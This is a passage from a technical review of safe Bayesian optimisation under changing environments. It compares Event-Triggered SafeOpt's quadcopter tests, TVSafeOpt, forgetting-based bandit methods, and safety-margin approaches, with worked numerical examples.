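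The Gaussian process links A and B only if they are close together. One of the four gains corrects horizontal errors that persist over time. The model's length scale for this gain is 0.025, and the search range is 0 to 10. Under the kernel that Holzapfel and colleagues used, two settings that differ by 0.1 in this gain alone have a correlation of about 0.005, so a flight with one gives almost no information about the other.

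B could also become unsafe without ETSO detecting it. That matters less, because ETSO does not fly B while it exploits, and after the next alarm it no longer relies on B's old scores.

A large enough improvement in A itself raises an alarm, since the trigger responds to deviations in both directions. ETSO then returns to the backup and searches again, even if A is still the best choice. This reduces reward without improving safety, though it might lead to better gains.

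Occasional flights with other gains could reveal a rise in B, but they would use up scarce hardware flights. In a run of 20, an exploration rate of 0.1 uses two. Retesting the backup would be the safest choice, since ETSO already assumes that the backup is safe in every environment, but it would only reveal changes close to the backup.

### The quadcopter experiments

Holzapfel and colleagues tested three kinds of change, each in simulation and on the real drone. The drone flew a flat figure eight before every change.

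| Change | Simulation: flights (exploratory) | Hardware: flights (exploratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Course becomes a flat hourglass | 60 (15) | 20 (9) |
| Figure eight gains climbs and descents | 60 (15) | 16 (7) |
| Gains of the inner tilt controller are scaled, by 0.65 in simulation and 0.40 on hardware | 60 (15) | 20 (9) |

They compared ETSO with the backup gains, a version of SafeOpt that explored throughout, and a version that stopped exploring when ETSO did, which amounts to ETSO without the trigger.

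The hourglass hardly changed the scores, and ETSO raised no alarm. In simulation, all three learning methods performed about equally well, and all did better than the backup. When the course changed to include climbs and descents, ETSO detected the change, restarted and outperformed both versions of SafeOpt in simulation. On hardware, it outperformed the version that stopped exploring and had the best gains of all the methods on the last flight.

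Only the change to the tilt controller led to crashes:

| Runs with a crash | SafeOpt, exploring throughout | SafeOpt, exploring only at first | ETSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, factor 0.65 | 50 of 50 | none | none |
| Hardware, factor 0.40 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | none |

The simulation is strong evidence that a learner should not keep exploring with an outdated safe set. The trigger improved performance after the change compared with the version that stopped exploring, but the simulation does not show that the trigger prevents crashes, because neither version crashed. The hardware result favours ETSO, but ten runs is a small sample. A method that crashed in 20% of runs would still have an 11% chance of completing ten without a crash.

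The performance figures for the changed tilt controller also leave out runs with a crash, which makes the methods that crashed look better than they were. On hardware, ETSO performed about as well as the version that explored throughout, but that version's average excludes the runs in which it crashed.

Every change came after the exploratory flights, when ETSO was using familiar gains and the trigger was at its most sensitive. None of the experiments tested a change during exploration, when the threshold can be several times as high, or a change that affected only gains ETSO was not using.

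The hardware runs were also short. In the 20-flight runs, the earliest possible switch was at the tenth flight. If that flight triggered the alarm, the new search would use the next nine flights and leave one to exploit the result. We still don't know how well ETSO performs over a long run with several switches.

### Assumptions behind the safety proof

Holzapfel and colleagues prove that ETSO stays safe across switches under three assumptions:

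- **The backup is safe in every environment.** It must keep the drone stable whatever changes, with some margin, and so must gains close to it.
- **ETSO detects every change that matters for performance.**
- **The first flight after a switch is survivable.** The gains in use at that moment must be at least critically stable, which means on the border between stable and unstable.

The proof relies on SafeOpt being safe with high probability before the switch and on the drone surviving the first flight after it. The alarm then sends ETSO back to a safe backup, and SafeOpt's original proof applies again from there.

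The argument holds only if the change is detected without delay. If the alarm comes after three flights instead of one, the second and third must also be survivable, and the assumptions do not guarantee this. During exploration, SafeOpt would select different gains for these flights from an outdated safe set.

The hardware tests suggest that even the first flight after a switch can be dangerous, because SafeOpt sometimes crashed after it had stopped exploring and kept to the same gains. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that the flights were not fully independent, because the previous gains still had some influence on the next flight despite a pause in between. Until its first alarm, ETSO chooses gains as SafeOpt does, so its first flight after a switch carries the same risk, and the trigger can only prevent crashes on later flights.

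For systems that might not survive this first trial, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest the crash-prevention strategies of GoSafe, a family of methods that monitors the system during a trial and hands over to a backup controller before the system fails. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review from September 2026, describes related methods that stop a trial early at signs of trouble such as oscillation. These methods are meant to save time, but stopping early could also limit the damage from a switch.

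Tonkens and colleagues' method for robots has the same gap right after a change, and they suggest steering the robot towards the nearest state that is still safe under the updated model. ETSO cannot correct a flight this way because its only feedback is a score at the end.

Even without a switch, the proof depends on SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee, which is usually lost when β is constant. Holzapfel and colleagues set β to 2, partly because wider bounds would have slowed learning and the drone's battery life is short. The 2026 review notes that such values may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. The quadcopter results are therefore best read as a test of a cautious heuristic.

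### Whether small changes matter

Li and colleagues, whose own method shrinks the safe set over time, object that the trigger may not fire reliably during a change, which they consider a safety risk. Holzapfel and colleagues argue that a learner should not detect every change. They give the example of the hourglass course, where ETSO did not respond to the change and performed as well as the other learning methods. A restart would have required another search for little gain.

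This defence is stronger the further the gains' score is from the safety limit of −1.232. A fall from −0.70 to −0.75 leaves the gains in use safe, but an equally small fall from −1.20 to −1.25 makes gains near the edge of the safe set unsafe. When ETSO exploits, it flies the gains with the best predicted score, which will usually be well above the limit. It visits the edge of the safe set mainly during exploration, when the trigger is also least sensitive. The case for ignoring small changes is therefore convincing for exploitation, but the objection of Li and colleagues carries more weight during exploration.

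A series of small changes is a problem in either phase. Each change may stay below the threshold, and the model gradually adjusts to the new scores, so the gains can come close to the limit without any single result triggering an alarm.

### Work since 2024

ETSO does not seem to have a direct successor. The 2026 review still uses it as the example of safe Bayesian optimisation with change detection, and names no later method that combines the two. The review describes methods that detect changes as promising when little is known about how a system will change, but warns that they fit a fixed model to changing data and so depend heavily on good assumptions about noise and smoothness. It counts the quadcopter study among laboratory demonstrations, whose main purpose is to show that a new method works on hardware in principle.

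The closest recent work is *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, from July 2026, which looks for changes in patients' characteristics, such as age, instead of in the results. Its safety constraint compares a new treatment with an estimate of how the same patient would have done under standard care. When the patients' characteristics change abruptly, for example because a trial moves to another hospital, the method pauses the search, observes the new patients for a while and re-weights its old data to match them. If 30% of the earlier patients were over 65 and 60% of the new ones are, each older patient in the old data gets a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of about 0.57.

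Unlike ETSO, this approach lets the learner notice the change without first trying a risky treatment. But it works only if patients with the same characteristics still respond as they did before. If a drug stops working for everyone while the mix of patients stays the same, the learner cannot detect the change from their characteristics. The quadcopter's switches pose the same problem, since the score is the only measurement ETSO receives.

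Other recent work handles change without an alarm. In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), several agents tune their own parameters at once, so each agent's results change as the others adjust. Each agent adds time as an input to its Gaussian process and predicts one step ahead. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) tests gradual wear and leaves abrupt switches for future work. It also suggests that future work could choose the reset period from the data, as Bayesian optimisation already does.

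## Forgetting and safety margins instead of detection

A learner with a change detector relies fully on its old results until the detector raises an alarm, then discards them. Without a detector, it can rely on each result gradually less as the result ages, or stay far enough from the safety limit to absorb any change that might happen before the next trial. Both approaches reduce reward even during long periods when nothing changes.

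### Sliding windows and discounting

Garivier and Moulines analysed two ways to forget old rewards. Sliding-window UCB computes its averages and uncertainty bonuses from the last $w$ rounds only. Discounted UCB keeps every reward but weights those from $n$ rounds ago by $q^n$, where the discount factor $q$ is slightly below 1. With $q = 0.999$ the weights add up to at most 1,000, so the learner's memory is about 1,000 rounds long.

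Under either rule, an option loses data while the learner neglects it. Its bonus grows until the learner tries it again, so old options get regular checks without a schedule of forced trials. In the running example, A pays 0.60 and B pays 0.50 before the switch. Applying the earlier UCB-1 index to a window gives these long-run rates:

| Window (rounds) | Share of rounds spent on B | Reward lost in 10,000 rounds if nothing changes |
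|---|---|---|
| 250 | 23% | 230 |
| 600 | 16% | 165 |
| 4,000 | 6% | 60 |
| No window | 3% | 31 |

In return, rewards from before a switch can mislead the learner for at most $w$ rounds.

The bound that Garivier and Moulines proved for discounted UCB shows the same trade-off. Let $M = 1/(1-q)$ be the length of the memory and $N$ the number of switches. The learner then plays an inferior option at most about

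$$c\,\frac{T}{M}\log M \;+\; N M \log M$$

times, where $c$ grows as the options become harder to tell apart. The first term is the permanent cost of forgetting, which remains even if $N$ is zero. The second is the cost of outdated data after each switch. A memory proportional to $\sqrt{T/N}$ balances the two and makes both grow as $\sqrt{NT}\log T$. Forced exploration led to nearly the same square root, with the exploration rate in the place of $1/M$.

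The learner needs to know $T$ and $N$ to choose this memory. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) gives the corresponding window as $2\sqrt{T\log T/N}$, which is about 600 rounds for one switch in 10,000 rounds and 200 for nine switches.

### No window length suits every environment

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows why a learner has to forget or restart. In its example, option 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while option 2 gives 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. A learner that makes random forced trials but never discards data will prefer option 1 until option 2 has as many new results as old ones. A higher exploration rate produces new results faster, but also leaves more old zeros to offset. At any exploration rate, the regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/8$, or 1,250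 for 10,000 rounds.

A window removes this problem but creates another. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that, for every window length, sliding-window UCB has a worst-case regret of at least

$$\frac{T^{2/3}\,\sqrt[3]{K\ln T}}{20}$$

in environments with at most one switch, or $T/20$ if that is smaller. The proof uses two environments:

- In the first, nothing changes and the options differ by only about $\sqrt{K\ln w/w}$. A window of $w$ rounds never holds enough data to settle which is better, so the learner keeps paying for the same comparison. A short window makes this worse.
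- In the second, one switch leaves an inferior option with the highest index until the old rewards drop out of the window. A long window makes this worse.

The first loss is roughly $T\sqrt{K\ln w/w}$ and the second is proportional to $w$. Setting them equal gives the $T^{2/3}$ in the theorem. EXP3.S, an older randomised algorithm, has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ in the same environments, so the higher regret comes from using a window and is not inherent to the problem.

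This does not contradict the square root in Garivier and Moulines's bound, because they hold the difference between the options fixed as the run gets longer, while Mendelson and Tadmor choose a difference that makes the problem hard for the given window. The result matters little in short runs, since the lower bound is only about 61 for two options and 10,000 rounds.

### Drift favours detection until it becomes very fast

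One would expect forgetting to do best when the environment drifts constantly and never jumps. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested this by comparing DAL, their detect-and-restart method, with WeightUCB, which discounts older data. The hidden reward weights took a small random step in every round. They gave WeightUCB, but not DAL, the true amount of variation in each run.

DAL did better under slow drift. At the smallest steps tested, WeightUCB had 7.3 times DAL's regret in generalised linear bandits, where an S-shaped curve turns the weighted sum into a mean reward. It had 3.4 times DAL's regret in self-concordant bandits, which in this experiment used a similar curve but gave rewards of 0 or 1.

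As the steps grew, WeightUCB overtook DAL at a maximum step of about 0.1 in linear bandits and about 1 in self-concordant bandits. In generalised linear bandits, it came within 3–4% of DAL but did not overtake it.

These crossing points correspond to very fast drift. The weights lie in a ball of radius 1 in the linear case and 3 in the self-concordant case, and at the crossing points a random walk covers that radius in about 100 and 10 rounds, respectively. Under slower drift, recent data look almost stationary, and DAL restarts only once the accumulated shift is large enough to detect. Gerogiannis and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the results, since DAL's theorem does not cover drift.

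Neither approach can make the loss per round vanish if the drift never stops, although slower drift reduces it. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) notes that regret generally grows in proportion to the length of the run when drift never stops.

### Forgetting makes the safe set expire

None of these bandit methods has a safety limit. With a limit, the learner also needs old data as evidence that an option is safe. Suppose the limit is 0.40, as before, and rewards are 0 or 1. With bounds of two standard errors, the learner needs about 100 results to show that B, with a mean of 0.50, is safe. If it uses a window of 600 rounds, it has to choose B about one round in six to keep it in the safe set. If the window holds fewer results than that, the learner is no longer allowed to try B, and if results from other options give no information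 about B, it can never collect the missing evidence.

Gaussian-process methods reduce this upkeep because results at one setting are also evidence about nearby settings. They can forget old results by including time as a kernel input alongside the setting, so that the correlation between two results falls as the time between them grows.

### TVSafeOpt and one update in numbers

TVSafeOpt, Li and colleagues' method that lets the safe set shrink, combines such a kernel with an explicit margin. For every round, the user supplies a bound $L(t)$ on how much any setting's reward or safety value can change before the next round. The user also supplies $L_x$, SafeOpt's limit on how fast the function changes with distance.

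Suppose the safety limit is 0, $L(t)$ is always 0.05 and $L_x$ is 1. After the last round, the interval for the safety value of setting $x$ ran from 0.30 to 0.70.

1. **Widen the old interval.** The value may have moved by 0.05 in either direction, so the interval becomes 0.25 to 0.75.
2. **Intersect it with the new one.** If the Gaussian process now gives 0.20 to 0.60, the overlap is 0.25 to 0.60. SafeOpt would have skipped the widening and kept 0.30 as its lower bound.
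3. **Recompute the safe set.** A setting $x'$ qualifies if some setting $x$ in the previous safe set satisfies
$$\ell_t(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') - L(t) \;\ge\; 0.$$
Here $0.25 - 0.05$ leaves 0.20, so $x$ qualifies every setting within a distance of 0.20. In SafeOpt, the distance would be 0.30.
4. **Choose the next trial.** As in SafeOpt, the algorithm picks the maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

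The lower bound for $x$ starts at 0.30 and falls by 0.05 per round if new results stop supporting $x$. It has to stay at 0.05 or above, so $x$ drops out in the sixth round unless a neighbour still qualifies it. SafeOpt tends to avoid settings that are already well measured, but the growing intervals in TVSafeOpt make even those settings uncertain again, so they become candidates for another trial.

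Li and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every setting in the safe set is truly safe in every round. Their performance guarantee is weaker, since it applies once the environment has stopped changing and compares the learner only with settings it can reach while keeping a margin equal to the sum of $L(t)$ over the run. With $L(t) = 0.01$ in each of 100 rounds, that margin is 1.

### A possible switch can empty the safe set

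The safety proof allows sudden changes only if $L(t)$ is as large as the change. In the running example with the limit of 0.40, A may fall from 0.60 to 0.30 in a single round. If the learner doesn't know when, $L(t)$ has to be at least 0.30 in every round. A then qualifies only if its lower bound is at least

$$0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70,$$

but a valid lower bound cannot exceed A's mean of 0.60. B fails too, so the safe set is empty before anything has changed. TVSafeOpt stops when this happens.

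The rule is slightly stricter than the proof requires, because widening the interval already covers the step into the current round. Dropping the second subtraction would not help here, because no valid lower bound can reach 0.40 if A might already have fallen to 0.30. To guarantee safety in the first trial after a switch, any learner can use only options that would still be safe after the switch. Event-Triggered SafeOpt instead assumes that the system can survive a switch with the gains in use.

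Knowing when changes can occur would help a lot, since $L(t)$ may vary. If a machine's load changes only at the start of a shift, $L(t)$ can be large in that round and small in all others. Sudden changes would still be difficult to handle because the kernel assumes smooth variation over time. A function that jumps between two rounds has a very large norm, which requires a much larger β.

### What TVSafeOpt gains and loses in tests

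Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt on a synthetic problem with two variables. The safe region was a disc of radius 1 that moved back and forth every 50 steps, by at most about 0.06 per step. The only setting known to be safe at the start later became unsafe for a while. SafeOpt continued to treat it as safe, while TVSafeOpt dropped it in time. TVSafeOpt's regret was also 77.3% lower, so in this case the margin did not reduce reward overall.

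The second test simulated a station with three gas compressors. The algorithms chose the flow through each compressor to meet demand with as little power as possible. Demand, pressure conditions and wear followed recorded data. The table compares TVSafeOpt with SafeOpt and a method that replaces the compressors' curved operating limits with straight lines.

| TVSafeOpt compared with | Unsafe settings in the safe set | Share of the truly safe region covered | Regret |
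|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 73.9% lower | 40.0% lower | 74.9% higher |
| Straight-line limits | 97.6% lower | 61.4% lower | 208.1% higher |

The first column counts the unsafe settings that the algorithm's rules would have allowed it to try, not the unsafe trials it ran. Part of the difference in regret may also come from reward that the other two methods collected at unsafe settings.

The safe set still contained some unsafe settings, although the theorem rules this out with high probability. One likely reason is that the experiments use a variant, described in the paper's appendix, that avoids the Lipschitz constants $L_x$ and $L(t)$ because they are hard to estimate. The variant admits to the safe set any setting whose lower bound is at least 0. The tests are therefore better evidence about forgetting through the kernel than about margins based on $L(t)$, and neither test included a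 sudden switch.

Forgetting through a kernel adds another setting to choose, which is how quickly old results lose relevance. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* warns that safety depends heavily on such settings, that bad choices have led to violations, and that it is often unclear how to choose them for an unknown function.

### Forgetting for wear, a signal for sudden changes

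König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) handled gradual and sudden changes differently in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*. They tuned three controller parameters for a rotational drive, a motor that positions parts in industrial machines. Each trial had to keep both vibration and the largest position error below a limit. Their algorithm builds on GoOSE, which lets an ordinary optimiser suggest a setting and enlarges the safe set only as far as needed to check that suggestion.

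For gradual change, they simulated a drive whose damping rose by 30% over 300 iterations. The correlation over time between two results $n$ iterations apart was $0.9999^{n/2}$, so the learner forgot slowly. If it once knew a value exactly, the standard deviation for that value rose to about 5% of its original level after 30 iterations and 17% after 300. None of the ten repetitions broke a limit.

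The drawback was continual searching. The algorithm stops exploring only when no setting is likely to bring a clear improvement, which on average was true in just 74 of the 300 iterations. Under fixed conditions, it had found the best controller after a median of 35.5 iterations.

For sudden changes, König and colleagues gave the algorithm a measurement that revealed the drive's condition. In one simulation, they doubled the moment of inertia after 100 iterations and restored it after another 100. The noise level in the velocity signal showed which inertia applied, so the model used it as an extra input. In a hardware test, they wrapped elastic bands around the axis to increase friction, and the algorithm could recognise the change from the average torque. There were no violations in either test.

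Without the extra input in the simulation, the algorithm repeatedly broke both limits after the inertia returned to its original value. It had learned that aggressive controllers were safe under the heavier load and kept using them under the lighter one. In the gradual test without the time input, the algorithm also began to use unsafe settings, even though it still chose its best controller using only the last 30 iterations. Limiting the comparison to recent results did not help as long as the safety model treated old and new data alike.

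The signal can replace detection only where it is available and at least one controller is known to be safe for each possible condition. Unlike that signal, the quadcopter's flight score mixes the effect of the gains with the effect of any change.

### Zero violations when the limit moves slowly

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, study margins without any exploration. In their setting, the learner sees the complete loss and constraint functions after every round, including for options it did not choose. It still has to choose before it sees the current constraint. Write the constraint as $g_t(x) \le 0$, and let $L$ be the most it can change at any option between rounds. Their simplest method solves the previous round's problem with a tighter constraint, $g_{t-1}(x) + L \le 0$. Safety follows in one line:

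$$g_t(x_t) \;\le\; g_{t-1}(x_t) + L \;\le\; 0.$$

A second algorithm gives the same guarantee with less computation. Both algorithms need convex functions, a known safe starting point and some slack in the constraint every round.

For strongly convex losses, dynamic regret is of order

$$\sqrt{(V_f + V_g)\,T},$$

where $V_f$ is the total change in the losses and $V_g = LT$ is the most that the constraint could change over the run. If the losses stay fixed, this equals $T\sqrt{L}$. With the constant set to 1 and $T$ = 10,000, it comes to 100 for $L$ = 0.0001 and 1,000 for $L$ = 0.01.

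To cover a single fall of 0.30 at an unknown time, $L$ has to be 0.30, which gives a bound of about 5,500. A bound based on the total change, which is only 0.30, would be about 55. The larger bound allows for a switch in every round, even though only one occurs. These are upper bounds, and Hamoud and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work. They exclude large abrupt changes because these can make safety impossible to guarantee.

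The learner sees everything after each round, so it does not need to explore, and this part of the loss comes only from caution. A safe learner with bandit feedback would also incur loss from exploring.

### Limiting the rate of violations

A third approach accepts some violations and controls how often they happen. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* builds on a version of SafeOpt with conformal prediction, a technique that sets the width of an error band from past errors instead of from assumptions about the function. The learner keeps a running score of how far its violations exceed the permitted rate. With the settings used in the experiments, each violation raises the score by nearly 0.2 and each safe round lowers it slightly. The score determines β, the factor that sets the width of the confidence intervals:

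| Score | β |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 |
| 1 | infinite |

At a score of 1, the learner can use only options that are safe regardless of the model.

This keeps the share of violations over the whole run below the target without assuming a fixed environment. After a switch, violations make the learner more cautious, even if it hasn't detected the switch. The experiments use a target of 10% over 100 rounds, so up to ten trials may break the limit. That could be acceptable for film recommendations, but not for a quadcopter.

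The feedback works only if the learner can see whether each trial broke the limit. The learner can't see this when the limit compares a new treatment with an estimate of what standard care would have achieved, and that estimate goes out of date when the patient population changes. Handling change-points therefore requires detection again, along with the pause and re-weighting described earlier, and the proof assumes that the algorithm detects the change immediately.

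The test used randomly generated functions instead of patients. A single context variable, representing the patients' characteristics, jumped from between 0 and 1 to between 4 and 5. With correct re-weighting, violations stayed below the target. When the algorithm ignored the jump, its guarantee failed, and the effect was worst when the jump came early.

The method needs no alarm for gradual drift, but alternating with standard care loses a large, fixed amount of reward. If standard care is worse than the best treatment by 0.10 per round, using it in half of 10,000 rounds loses 500 in total.

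### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Required knowledge | Response to a sudden switch |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window or discounted UCB | Length of the run and number of switches, to set the memory | Adapts as old data fade; no safety limit |
| TVSafeOpt | Kernel and norm bound, $L_x$, $L(t)$ for every round, a safe start | Safe only if $L(t)$ covers the switch |
| König and colleagues' version of GoOSE | Kernel, including how fast to forget; a safe controller for each condition | Needs a signal that identifies the condition |
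| Hamoud and colleagues' tightened constraint | Largest change per round, a safe start, full information after each round | Safe only if the margin covers the switch |
| Conformal SafeOpt with a standard of care | Type of shift, data that can stand in for standard care | Has to detect it and re-weight |

The methods with margins require an upper limit on the size of a change, but not the number or timing of switches. An engineer may find that limit just as hard to supply. If the true change exceeds it, the guarantee fails and the method raises no alarm.

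### A permanent cost against an occasional one

Suppose that a margin large enough to survive a switch exists, and that keeping it costs 0.02 in reward per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds. A learner with a detector uses the best setting instead. When that setting becomes unsafe, take the figures from A's earlier fall: a loss of about 10 in reward and 50 unsafe trials before the alarm. With $N$ such switches, the margin is the better choice if the harm from one unsafe trial is worth more than

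$$\frac{200 - 10N}{50N}$$

in reward. For one switch this is 3.8, for four it is 0.8 and for ten it is 0.2. Margins therefore suit frequent switches and serious harm, while detection suits rare switches and harm that the learner can make up for. False alarms would shift the comparison towards margins, since each one forces the learner to rebuild its safe set.

Detection also permanently reduces performance if the learner makes forced trials to find hidden improvements. With a fixed margin, the learner avoids these trials but doesn't find the improvements. Forgetting leads the learner back to neglected options, but only those it can still show are safe.

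The two approaches could also be combined, with $L(t)$ covering only slow drift and a detector handling the rare jumps. $L(t)$ could then stay small. The first trial after a jump would remain unprotected, as in Event-Triggered SafeOpt, but the margin would stop a series of small changes from carrying the learner past the limit unnoticed. Neither Li and colleagues nor Holzapfel and colleagues tested this combination.
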